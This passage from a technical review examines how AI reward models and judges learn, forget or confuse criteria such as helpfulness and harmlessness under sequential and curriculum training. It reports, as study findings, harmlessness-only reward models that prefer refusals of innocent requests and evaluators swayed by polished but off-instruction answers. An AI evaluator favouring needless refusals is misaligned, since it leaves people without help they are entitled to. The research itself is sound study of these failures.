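4. They showed each pair to ChatGPT-based evaluators eight times and threw it out if most of the verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

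Suppose the instruction asks for a poem about autumn. The better response might be a clumsy poem about autumn, while the worse one is a polished poem about spring. The filter keeps the pairs on which polish misled the evaluators. An evaluator that rates polished answers lower will therefore score well above chance, even if it ignores the instruction.

Several results support this explanation. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 64.2% on Neighbor with a plain prompt. In *CARMO* (2024), a paper on generating criteria for judges, four general-purpose models including GPT-4o scored between 40% and 53%. The harmlessness-only reward models scored 78.9%, even though they were built on the smallest GPT-2, which would not be expected to understand instructions better than GPT-4.

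The harmlessness-only models did poorly on easier pairs, which suggests that harmlessness training had not taught them to check responses against instructions. On LLMBar Natural, whose pairs come from existing preference data and were not selected to mislead, they scored 44.44%, while GPT-4 scored 93.5%. On a separate four-option test of precise instructions, they scored 26.28%, about the same as guessing. On AlpacaEval Easy, where the more polished answer is usually the right one, they were wrong 82% of the time. When Tanwar and Atanasova disabled the neurons most active on harmlessness data, the score on Neighbor fell and the score on AlpacaEval Easy rose, as one would expect if the same habit had caused both original scores.

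A small amount of real transfer is still possible. One could test for it by rewriting the pairs so that both responses are equally polished but only one follows the instruction. If the evaluator's advantage then disappeared, it had come from a preference for polished responses.

The helpfulness-only models scored 23.47%, which means they usually preferred the wrong response. Following the instruction is surely part of being helpful, so they failed on part of the criterion they were trained on. Larger reward models have the same weakness. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, Starling-RM-34B chose the right response on 91% of the Natural pairs but only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs.

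### Larger models and other data

In the 2026 study, the harmlessness-only models got slightly worse with size on the safe XSTest requests in both families, from 6.7% to 3.2% for GPT-2 and from 8.3% to 4.4% for SmolLM2. All six starting models are tiny by current standards, and a more capable model might detect from the request itself that a refusal is inappropriate. However, the 52-billion-parameter model of 2022 was also well below chance when trained on only one kind of data.

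Outside these experiments, Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM-13b, a public reward model with 13 billion parameters, as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. It scored 18% on dangerous requests and 21% on offensive ones, but 66.2% on the unsafe requests in XSTest. So inversion can occur in a larger model, but there it may depend on the kind of request, which hardly mattered in the small helpfulness-only models.

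A bigger worry is that the 2022 and 2026 experiments used the same collection of comparisons. The 2026 results confirm the earlier ones with new models and new tests, but they don't show that the effect would appear with other labels. The collection is at least widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

The different prompts in its two halves may also explain part of the inversion and some of the losses that Bhandari and colleagues measured, because a harmlessness-only model is trained on hardly any ordinary requests. Training on a harmlessness data set that included innocent requests, and marked needless refusals as no safer than answers, would push a reward model much less towards favouring refusals everywhere.

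## Does later training on one criterion erase an earlier one?

Most of the reward models in those experiments learned only one criterion, so they had no earlier training on the other to lose. But when a developer corrects a working evaluator, the evaluator may already rank responses well for helpfulness before training on harmlessness begins, and it may lose some of that ability. Researchers call a measured loss of this kind *forgetting*.

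Bhandari and colleagues offer the most detailed measurements. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on one criterion and then on another, and tested it on both after each stage. They ran both orders on four data sets:

- HH-RLHF is the public release of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Each stage used up to 9,000 pairs.
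- PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two criteria, again with up to 9,000 pairs per stage, but with a much clearer signal for harmlessness.
- HelpSteer2 contains ratings from 0 to 4 for several qualities. The researchers chose coherence and verbosity, meaning the amount of detail, and paired responses whose ratings differed by at least one point. This gave them about 2,000 pairs for each quality.
- UltraFeedback also contains ratings, from which they built 7,000 pairs each for instruction-following and honesty.

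### Keeping the reference fixed

During training, DPO measures margins against the model that the stage started from. Every margin is therefore zero when stage two begins, even though the model still has everything it learned in stage one. For testing, Bhandari and colleagues use the original Llama model, $\pi_0$, as the reference throughout:

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}\right]$$

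For the pair of answers about cooked rice, suppose the original model gives the accurate answer a log-probability of −60 and the inaccurate one −55. Stage one trains on accuracy and moves these to −58 and −57. The gap has shifted by 4 in favor of the accurate answer, so with the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.3 the margin is 1.2. Stage two trains on politeness and moves the log-probabilities to −59 and −56.5. Measured against the original model, the margin is now 0.75, so the pair has lost over a third of its margin but still counts as correct. Measured against the stage-one model, the margin would be −0.45 and the pair would count as incorrect, because that comparison leaves out the gain from stage one.

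Relative accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so 50% means no net change from the original model.

### Which criteria survived

The table gives relative accuracy on the criterion the model learned first. The last column comes from the run in the opposite order and gives accuracy on that same criterion after training only on the other one.

| Data set | Learned first | Learned second | After stage one | After stage two | After training only on the other criterion |
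|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
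| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

On HH-RLHF, later training seriously weakened the earlier criterion but did not erase it. The second stage removed about a third of the model's gain on harmlessness when harmlessness came first, and about two-thirds of its gain on helpfulness when helpfulness came first. A model trained only on harmlessness scored 38.1% on helpfulness, while one trained on helpfulness first scored 55.4% after the same harmlessness data. Both orders ended with similar scores, about 60% on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness. The earlier criterion stayed at or above 50% in all eight runs.

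In three runs, the evaluator retained the criterion it learned first. In all three cases, training on the other criterion alone also raised accuracy on the first one far above 50%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, probably because the preferred answers in the helpfulness pairs are mostly benign. The second stage therefore continued to reinforce harmlessness. Bhandari and colleagues put more weight on the strength of the harmlessness signal, which produced an average margin of 14.1 after stage one, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF. Both explanations may be right.

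In the other five runs, accuracy on the earlier criterion fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points, even in the two where the other criterion's data were close to neutral (51.2% and 51.4% in the last column). So forgetting doesn't seem to require a conflict between the criteria. The two-weight scorer also lost helpfulness when trained on labels unrelated to helpfulness. Eight runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but the researchers also measured gradients and found little direct opposition between the stages, which also suggests it.

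The UltraFeedback runs are weak evidence that a separate criterion can survive later training on another. Training on instruction-following raised honesty to 84.3%, slightly more than training on honesty itself did, and the reverse was also true. The two sets of labels evidently favour mostly the same kinds of response, so the second stage was close to more training on the first criterion.

### Losses that an average conceals

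Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual pairs through the two stages. For this, they used a simpler margin without a reference model. It is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the better response minus that of the worse one. They sorted the pairs by their margin after stage one and split them into four equal groups.

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, about 61% of the helpfulness pairs lost margin, and the average loss across all pairs was 0.042. The quarter with the largest margins, where the model had most clearly favoured the better response, lost an average of 0.093, while the quarter with the smallest margins did not change on average. A developer might have assumed that the pairs with the largest margins were safe.

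The average was more misleading for coherence. After training on verbosity, the mean coherence margin rose by only 0.004, yet 57% of pairs lost margin. Gains among pairs with the smallest margins offset losses among those with the largest.

Forgetting does not always follow this pattern. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the losses were concentrated in the half of the pairs with the smaller margins. In the remaining five runs, the quarter with the largest margins gained the most.

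Some of the pattern may also be regression to the mean. A pair can land in the top quarter partly because stage one happened to raise its margin unusually far, and almost any further training would then tend to lower it. This effect would produce gains at the bottom and losses at the top, as in the coherence result. Sorting the pairs by their margins from a separate training run with a different random seed would help rule this out.

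Whether later training seems to erase an earlier criterion also depends on the measure. On HelpSteer2, coherence training cut relative accuracy on verbosity from 86.1% to 80.1%, but the per-token margin rose on 61% of the same pairs. The relative measure uses the probability of the whole response, while the per-token measure averages over its length, and length is a large part of verbosity. It is hard to tell from these two numbers alone whether the model had forgotten verbosity.

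### What the experiment leaves out

The biggest omission is a model trained on both criteria together. The HH-RLHF runs ended with moderate scores on both criteria, but that could happen whenever a model learns two criteria that partly conflict, whether in sequence or together.

*LifeAlign* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference data sets, including both halves of HH-RLHF, either in turn or all together. A language model then graded its answers on all six. The average grade was 39.7 after plain sequential training and 57.0 after joint training. Six separate models, one for each data set, averaged 54.8. One model could therefore learn all six data sets at once, and most of the drop in grades came from learning them one after another. However, every stage began with ordinary supervised training on example answers, at a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO step, and this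 may have caused much of the damage. The grades also measure how well the model writes answers rather than how well it ranks them.

Bhandari and colleagues used one model and one random seed, and trained only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's total. The smallest of the five drops, 5.6 points on 1,000 test pairs, is probably too large to be sampling error in the test set, but we can't tell from one run how much a second would differ.

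Their models are also implicit evaluators, so in one respect the results could understate how much a dedicated reward model would forget. DPO's loss discourages the model from moving far from its reference, which in stage two is the stage-one model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does not.

### Explicit reward models updated in stages

The clearest direct evidence comes from robotics, where a reward model scores a robot's situation and action instead of a prompt and response. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model in simulation to reward a robot arm for closing a drawer. They then fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 new comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right-hand side. Afterwards, only a narrow range of situations and actions still received a high reward. A policy trained on the new scores would learn to avoid the left, but it might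 push against the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this "catastrophic reward forgetting".

They also saw the effects in the policies. In a simulated button-pressing task, after fine-tuning on 200 new comparisons, the policy averaged a return of 210 on the original task, compared with 1,044 when they protected the original reward model with a method described below. With 400 new comparisons, the unprotected version recovered to 1,290. When a real four-legged robot had to follow a person, the policy from the fully fine-tuned reward model reached its goal in only 2 of 20 trials, compared with 13 of 20 for the protected one.

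More data on the new preference probably helped because the simulated annotator judged each pair by the sum of the original and new rewards, so every label carried some information about the original task. The reward model still lost much of what it had learned about that task. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since a few hundred comparisons cover only a small part of what the robot could do. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a correction that uses a narrow set of prompts and damages the scores on all the others.

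It is unclear how far this carries over to language reward models. The reward model in that study was a small network with three hidden layers of 256 units and no general training, while a language reward model starts with broad knowledge from text. But that knowledge doesn't fully protect it, since Bai and colleagues' reward models had it and still scored below chance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) updated language reward models over four rounds. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators, and then trained a new reward model and policy. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds produced the best policies. Those trained only on the newest comparisons produced worse policies, though still far better ones than the reward model from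 round one did.

This is not quite forgetting, because each new reward model started from the same base, so it had nothing to forget. The criterion also stayed the same throughout. None of these studies trains an explicit language reward model on one criterion and then on another, which is the case that matters most here.

### Replaying old data

The most common remedy is *replay*, which mixes some of the old data into each new stage. A developer who adds harmlessness to a helpfulness evaluator would keep some of the helpfulness pairs in the training set. In the two-weight scorer, those pairs counteract the decay of the weight on helpfulness.

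Experiments with Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR) give some idea of how much old data this takes. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *COPR* to avoid retraining a model from scratch whenever preferences change. A second paper on the method, also titled *COPR* (2024), trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, and finally to write positive film reviews. It varied the share of old data that the model saw again. It measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, averaged over the earlier tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

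| Old data replayed | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | 0.019 |

Replaying a tenth of the old data came very close to the 0.786 average from retraining on all the data. Increasing replay from 1% to 2% roughly halved forgetting. Differences above 2% are harder to interpret because forgetting at 5% replay ranged from 0.027 to 0.049 depending on the order of the three tasks.

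COPR goes beyond retraining on old examples by giving the model fixed targets for them. For each prompt, it converts a preference ranking of several responses into fixed rewards, which are −0.5 and 0.5 when there are two responses. It then uses the formula behind DPO, with the previous stage's model as the reference, to calculate how an ideal policy would divide its probability between the responses. It stores these probabilities as targets for a small sample of prompts. In later stages, it penalises the model for departing from the targets, and it raises the penalty whenever the departure grows larger than it was at the start of the stage. The fixed targets are meant to prevent the overfitting that can occur when DPO replays a few old pairs. Widening the margin between two responses always lowers the DPO loss, so repeated training on the same pairs keeps widening their margins.

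Most of the benefit still seems to come from replaying the old data. The average score was 0.700 with no protection for the old tasks, 0.755 with ordinary training on the replayed examples, and 0.774 with the penalty.

These percentages don't apply directly to evaluators, because the benchmark's stages are different tasks rather than different criteria. A model can tell from the prompt whether to write a summary or a film review, but helpfulness and harmlessness can both apply to the same response. The benchmark also can't show whether harmlessness survived later training, because it scored the question-answering task with SteamSHP-XL, which did far worse than chance on harmlessness in Meta's tests.

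An explicit reward model may need more old data than this. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained teams of language models over several rounds and varied the weight given to older comparisons, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (weighted the same as new ones). The version with an explicit reward model did best with a weight above 0.5 in all four of its tasks, while the version based on DPO usually did best between 0 and 0.2. The researchers suggest that a reward model needs more varied data to represent the preferences completely. They didn't test for forgetting, but their result is a reason to be careful about applying replay rates from DPO experiments to explicit reward models.

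In the robotics experiments, adding the original data back prevented most of the damage in the button-pressing task, where the return on the original task was 1,035 instead of 210. But in the drawer task with 200 comparisons, it gave a lower average return than plain fine-tuning (2,432 against 2,971), although both figures varied widely between runs.

Replay also requires the developer to still have the old comparisons and permission to use them. Zhang and colleagues mention privacy as one obstacle to retraining on them. If the developer trains on all the data, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best set-up, training the reward model takes more compute every round. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the amount of data constant by sampling from all rounds, but this worked only slightly better than using the newest data alone.

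They also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data and averaging the scores from all rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging did no better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round it did nearly as well as training on all the data. Training the policy takes more compute with this method, because the developer has to run every old reward model on every response.

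### Restricting how far the model moves

A developer without the old data can instead limit how much the new stage changes the model. *RL's Razor* (2025), a comparison of training methods for policies, found that models forgot more the further their outputs moved from where they started, measured by KL divergence. Forgetting was particularly severe with supervised training on mathematics, which produced small gains on the new task and sharp losses elsewhere.

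Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a well-known way of restricting change. After the old task, it estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ was to performance, written $F_i$, and then adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight according to how much it mattered in earlier training. In the second *COPR* paper, adding EWC to supervised training cut forgetting from 0.043 to 0.013, which was lower than COPR's. But the average final score was 0.736, compared with COPR's 0.774. Some of that gap comes from the supervised training, which didn't use the worse responses.

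A model that forgets little may still score poorly because it learned little. *LifeAlign* tested L2P, a method that freezes the model and learns short prompts for each task. Grades on the earlier tasks rose by 3.3 points on average as training continued, so by this measure L2P forgot nothing. But its final grade was 34.0, below the 39.7 of sequential training with no protection against forgetting. A developer therefore needs to look at the final score on every criterion, as well as the change since each stage.

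Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change in another way. It freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 256 × 256 matrix and the correction has rank 16, the developer trains about 8,200 numbers instead of 65,536. Marta and colleagues used this kind of low-rank correction to protect their reward model. They compared the updated reward models with the original using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by a constant. The distance was 0.216 for the low-rank update and 0.327 for full fine-tuning without protection. Adding the original data back barely helped, giving a distance of 0.311.

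The low-rank version did better on the original task but was slower at first to learn the new preference. After 200 comparisons in the drawer task, it scored −94 on the new preference, while the fully fine-tuned version scored −18, where 0 is the best possible score. By 400 comparisons the low-rank version was ahead, at −3.9 against −10.7, and it still did better on the original task.

But low-rank updates don't guarantee that an earlier criterion survives. Every loss Bhandari and colleagues measured happened with rank-32 LoRA. Their second stage kept training the same low-rank update that held the first criterion, so freezing the original Llama weights didn't protect it.

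*LifeAlign* tries to protect earlier corrections directly. After each stage, it removes the weakest components of the new correction, which it treats as noise. Of what remains, it halves the part that overlaps with directions used in earlier stages, keeps the part at right angles to them, and adds both to the model. It also replays old data, using a modified DPO loss that gives very little weight to pairs with a large margin.

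With replay alone, the Qwen model's final grade was 49.1. Adding only the modified loss raised this to 51.8, adding only the filtering of corrections raised it to 55.6, and adding both raised it to 57.4, about the same as joint training. The gain was much smaller on a Mistral model of similar size, where replay alone scored 59.4 and the full method scored 60.1, little improvement for the added complexity.

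If the developer freezes an evaluator and trains a separate low-rank correction for each new criterion, removing the correction restores the old evaluator exactly, which replay cannot do. Marta and colleagues also varied the correction's weight and found that a larger weight improved the new behaviour but worsened performance on the original task. The developer can therefore choose the balance after training, but someone still has to measure both criteria to know what weight to use.

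## Does the order of the training data matter?

One way to order an evaluator's data is to train it on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. A more familiar way is *curriculum training*, which shows a model its examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. A preference pair is easy when one response is plainly better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) measures difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings, so a pair rated 9 and 2 would come before one rated 7 and 6.

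Developers can order training data by difficulty, label quality or criterion. Most published curricula order it by difficulty, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether an evaluator loses the ability to judge a criterion. If every label concerns harmlessness, the evaluator could lose the ability to judge helpfulness whatever the order of the data.

The two-weight scorer shows the difference. Suppose both weights start at zero, the readings are exact, the two criteria are uncorrelated and the step size is 0.1. Harmlessness labels pull the harmlessness weight $w_A$ toward 1, and each step shrinks the remaining distance:

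$$(1 - w_A) \;\leftarrow\; (1 - 0.1v)\,(1 - w_A)$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the harmlessness differences in that batch. Easy pairs have larger differences, so they change the weight more. But the order of the factors doesn't affect their product, so the final weight is the same whether the easy pairs come first or last.

Ordering by criterion differs from ordering by difficulty because each criterion's labels move the weights toward a different target. Harmlessness labels move the weights on harmlessness and helpfulness toward 1 and 0, and helpfulness labels move them toward 0 and 1. With variances of 1, twenty steps on harmlessness followed by twenty on helpfulness leave the weights at about 0.11 and 0.88. Reversing the order swaps the two numbers, and alternating the steps leaves both weights near 0.5. Real evaluators aren't linear and their labels contain errors, so the order of difficulty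 can matter for them too.

### From easy pairs to hard ones

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, trained reward models on pairs of increasing difficulty. They controlled the difficulty by prompting a language model to write deliberately good or bad responses, and used a quarter of the prompts for each stage:

1. a deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one
2. an ordinary response against a deliberately bad one
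3. a deliberately good response against an ordinary one
4. two ordinary responses, with a 70-billion-parameter model choosing the better one

They trained separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on human-labelled pairs was 77% for harmlessness, 81% for helpfulness and 89% for summarisation, compared with 71%, 76% and 82% for ordinary training. But the ordinary reward models were trained only on pairs of the fourth kind, so the two methods differed in their data as well as its order.

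A cleaner test used the same four sets of pairs in different orders. The researchers trained a policy against each reward model, and GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with those of its starting model. The table shows how often the trained Llama policy won.

| Order of the four stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Random | 86% | 87% | 85% |
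| Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The easy-to-hard order also gave the best results on every task with a 2-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model. The differences are large. The hard-to-easy order did worse than ordinary training on only the fourth kind of pair, which gave 88%, 90% and 85%.

However, the random order shuffled whole stages, not individual pairs, so the experiment shows that some stage orders work better than others, but not that a curriculum beats mixing the same pairs together. The final stage may also explain much of the result. The easy-to-hard order ends with pairs of ordinary responses, which are probably the closest match to what a policy writes, while the hard-to-easy order ends with responses written to be plainly good or bad. A reward model might do best on the kind of pair it saw last, which would fit the evidence on forgetting.

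Lin and colleagues tested each reward model only on its own criterion, so a harmlessness model with 77% accuracy might still have always preferred unhelpful answers. They also tested some of the policies on general knowledge and school mathematics. Ordinary training lowered the Llama policy's knowledge score from 68.2% to 66.8%, while the curriculum left it at 68.3%. A curriculum might reduce side effects, but the change is small and the training data again differed in content as well as order.

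### Six orders for a judge

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, compared six orders when fine-tuning a judge on examples in 72 languages:

- random
- English first
- easy to hard
- hard to easy
- English first, then easy to hard
- English first, then hard to easy

They measured difficulty mainly by how consistently a smaller model judged an example correctly in five attempts, and then by the example's length. Training from easy to hard examples did best on a validation set of general preference comparisons, averaged over five random seeds. It also did best on most test-set measures, with minor exceptions.

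Unlike the reward models above, this judge learned several criteria, from data that included chat preferences, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Sorting by difficulty could also have moved some criteria toward the end, particularly because the sort used length and some kinds of task are longer than others. Nobody can tell from the ranking of the six orders how much of the benefit came from this change in the order of the criteria. A developer who chose the order using only the general validation set could miss a loss on safety.

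### The same question within safety training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared DPO on ordered safety pairs with DPO on shuffled ones. They started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards had already been removed. They counted a pair as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

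The full method has three stages of increasing difficulty, introduces harder pairs gradually within each stage and updates the DPO reference model between stages. It raised ranking accuracy on test pairs by only 1 to 3 percentage points, for example from 88.9% to 90.0% for Llama, but the average margin grew to about 2.5 times its usual size. Updating the reference probably accounts for part of this increase, because it resets the margins in the loss to zero and training then widens them again.

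The effect on the models' own answers was larger. After training on shuffled pairs, the three models gave harmful responses to unfamiliar dangerous prompts 23.5% of the time on average. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard, with no other changes, reduced this to 19.3%, and the full method reduced it to 9.9%. Order therefore seems to have helped, but most of the improvement needed the other parts of the method.

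Both the shuffled and the ordered models refused almost none of the innocent requests in XSTest, so safety training did not make them refuse everything. The 2026 reward models trained only on harmlessness, by contrast, preferred refusals on the same kind of request. But XSTest measures what the models write, so it doesn't show whether they would rank a refusal above a useful answer if used as evaluators.

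Outside evaluator training, results for easy-to-hard ordering are mixed. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random sampling when training language models on artificial logic problems, with either supervised or reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a small language model initially learned faster when easier text came first, but its lead had narrowed by the end of training. An order effect measured early in training may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect on the finished model.

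### Lower-quality data first

The reason for ordering data by quality is simpler. A developer may have millions of doubtful labels and far fewer good ones, and may want to train on the good ones last so that they have more influence on the final model. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a reward model trained this way. The company first used about 4 million lower-quality samples, which it had relabelled with several existing reward models. It then used about 350,000 high-quality samples, at about a thirteenth of the earlier peak learning rate.

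Some labels recorded how strong a preference was. A trusted pair had a target probability of 0.999, and a trusted tie had 0.5. If the existing reward models' output for a sample didn't match the human annotations, Cohere moved the sample to the lower-quality stage.

The company used two stages because it found that its reward models memorised their training data and that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried training their reward model for longer, but got the best results from a single pass. A developer who wants to train for longer therefore needs new pairs, even if they are of lower quality.

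The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but Cohere does not compare it with one trained in the opposite order or on a mixture of the data. If the 350,000 good samples cover fewer criteria than the 4 million others, the last stage could make the model worse at judging the missing criteria. The low learning rate would limit this damage but might not prevent it.

A large early stage of training can also matter very little. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, one starting from an ordinary 72-billion-parameter language model and the other from a version that had already learned from 15 million pairs. The version with the earlier preference training did better at first, but the ordinary one finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, 95.2% to 94.1%. Their safety scores were almost the same. The final 82,000 pairs seem to have largely determined how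 both models scored responses.

### Adding criteria to a policy one at a time

Some researchers do order training by criterion, but they apply the order to the policy and leave the evaluator fixed. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, used a frozen language model to score responses on 15 criteria, including accuracy, helpfulness, creativity and ethical compliance. Their method has three main steps:

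1. Train briefly on all 15 criteria to find which ones improve slowly or have unstable scores.
2. Start the main training with the hardest criterion.
3. Add the next criterion when recent scores on all the current ones stay close to their best level, or when a time limit runs out.

Once a criterion enters the reward, it stays there. If a response scores 0.9 on one criterion and 0.4 on another, the method gives them weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, so the weaker score counts for more.

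For a policy with 0.6 billion parameters, the average over 16 benchmarks rose from 32.8 to 44.8. Training on all 15 criteria from the start gave 39.3. Training in isolated stages, without keeping earlier criteria, gave 6.6 in one order and 5.2 in the other. The methods ranked the same for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

On many benchmarks where the untrained policy scored around 50, the isolated-stage versions scored below 10. Forgetting probably doesn't explain scores this low, because a policy that had merely forgotten some criteria should have kept most of its original ability. The training may have broken its ability to give usable answers. The isolated-stage method was also an adaptation that divided the data by source as a stand-in for criterion.

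The benefit of the order is also unclear. Adding the hard-to-easy order to the rest of the method raised the average from 42.2 to 44.8 in a single run, but Tong and colleagues did not try a random or reversed order with everything else unchanged. They also did not measure forgetting separately for each criterion. Changing the order also changes how much training each criterion gets, because criteria never leave the reward once they enter, so earlier ones get more training.

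*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tests order more directly, but with reward models for 12 users instead of different criteria. Its method trains a policy on one user's reward model after another, choosing a path toward users who are hard to satisfy. Shuffling the reward models along that path gave uniformly worse results with the same amount of training per stage. Here too, the reward models did not change.

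### Why staged reinforcement learning may forget less

Wang and colleagues give two main reasons why their staged reinforcement learning rarely erased earlier gains. The policy generates its own training responses, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn a reward. The reward also doesn't require one exact response, so the policy can improve on a new task without losing all its earlier behaviours.

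They note that forgetting can still occur when the rewards of two stages conflict sharply, especially on similar prompts. For example, one stage might reward short answers and the next detailed reasoning. They reduced this risk by keeping the prompts in different stages as distinct as possible and moving from general skills to specialised ones.

The exception appeared in their own pipeline, where training on general human preferences lowered the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score for following precise instructions from 66.3 to 45.5. The researchers blame overlapping prompts and a reward model whose preferences could conflict with strict constraints. The next stage rewarded instruction-following directly and raised the score to 83.3, but a measure of general answer quality fell from 89.9 to 86.3. They also tried the two stages in reverse order on another version of the model and report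 "much worse results", but give no figures.

The argument is weaker for an evaluator fitted to fixed preference labels. Suppose it has learned accuracy and now trains only on harmlessness pairs. It doesn't generate new accuracy comparisons, so unless the developer replays old pairs, nothing in its training data directly rewards it for still ranking four days above two weeks. Wang and colleagues draw the same contrast with supervised learning, where earlier examples disappear unless someone includes them again.

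An evaluator is also more likely to fall under their exception, because several criteria can apply to the same response. If the harmlessness labels rank a refusal higher and the helpfulness labels rank an answer higher, the training stages conflict on the prompts where the evaluator needs to balance the two criteria.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains an evaluator on the same data in three orders (one criterion at a time, the reverse, and shuffled) and tests every criterion after each run. The two-stage DPO runs by Bhandari and colleagues come closest, but did not include a shuffled run.

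A useful experiment would need a shared starting model, equal amounts of training, and matching learning rates. If the learning rate falls during training, the last criterion gets smaller updates, which could hide part of the order effect. Researchers would also need to test the evaluators after each stage and repeat the runs with several random seeds.

The labels would need checking too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav used a language model to classify responses in two popular data sets. It classified 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, and 87% of the rejected responses in their subset of HH-RLHF as safe. Some of these labels may still be right, because a preferred response can be unsafe and still be safer than its alternative, but a training stage called "safety" may be teaching something else.

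## Do language-model judges lose criteria when they are trained to judge?

A developer can't ask a reward model trained on harmlessness to score accuracy instead, but can name the criterion in a language-model judge's prompt. Given the two answers about cooked rice, the judge should pick the curt, correct one if the prompt names accuracy and the friendly, wrong one if it names warmth.

Developers often fine-tune a small model on thousands of past verdicts to get a judge that is cheaper than a large general model. If those verdicts record only which answer was better overall, the judge may learn to report its overall preference whichever criterion it is told to judge.

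### Four early judges

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. The judges did well on their own test sets. JudgeLM was right 82.4% of the time on its set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. Prometheus's scores correlated with the labels in its set at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's.

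The four judges did much worse on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks more polished. They were right 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the judges' training data. Three of the four were trained on verdicts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and at least one of the adversarial sets kept pairs that ChatGPT-based evaluators had judged wrongly, so these three may have learned the same mistakes.

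The most relevant test, run on Auto-J and Prometheus, compared each judge's original prompt, which asks for a general verdict, with a prompt that named a specific criterion.

| Test | Criterion | Auto-J, criterion named | Auto-J, original prompt | Prometheus, criterion named | Prometheus, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | Factuality | 58.3% | 59.6% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
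| HaluEval, summaries | Factuality | 53.1% | 53.5% | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Factuality | 63.1% | 64.5% | 51.0% | 53.4% |
| ToxicChat | Toxicity | 87.4% | 87.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| SALAD-Bench | Safety | 86.9% | 71.8% | not tested | not tested |

In the first four rows, naming the criterion lowered every score slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions. The last row doesn't fit this conclusion, because Auto-J gained 15 points when the prompt asked about safety. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that a judge ignored the prompt, since some verdicts could have become correct while others became wrong. Counting how many verdicts changed would have been a better test.

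### A judge that has become a classifier

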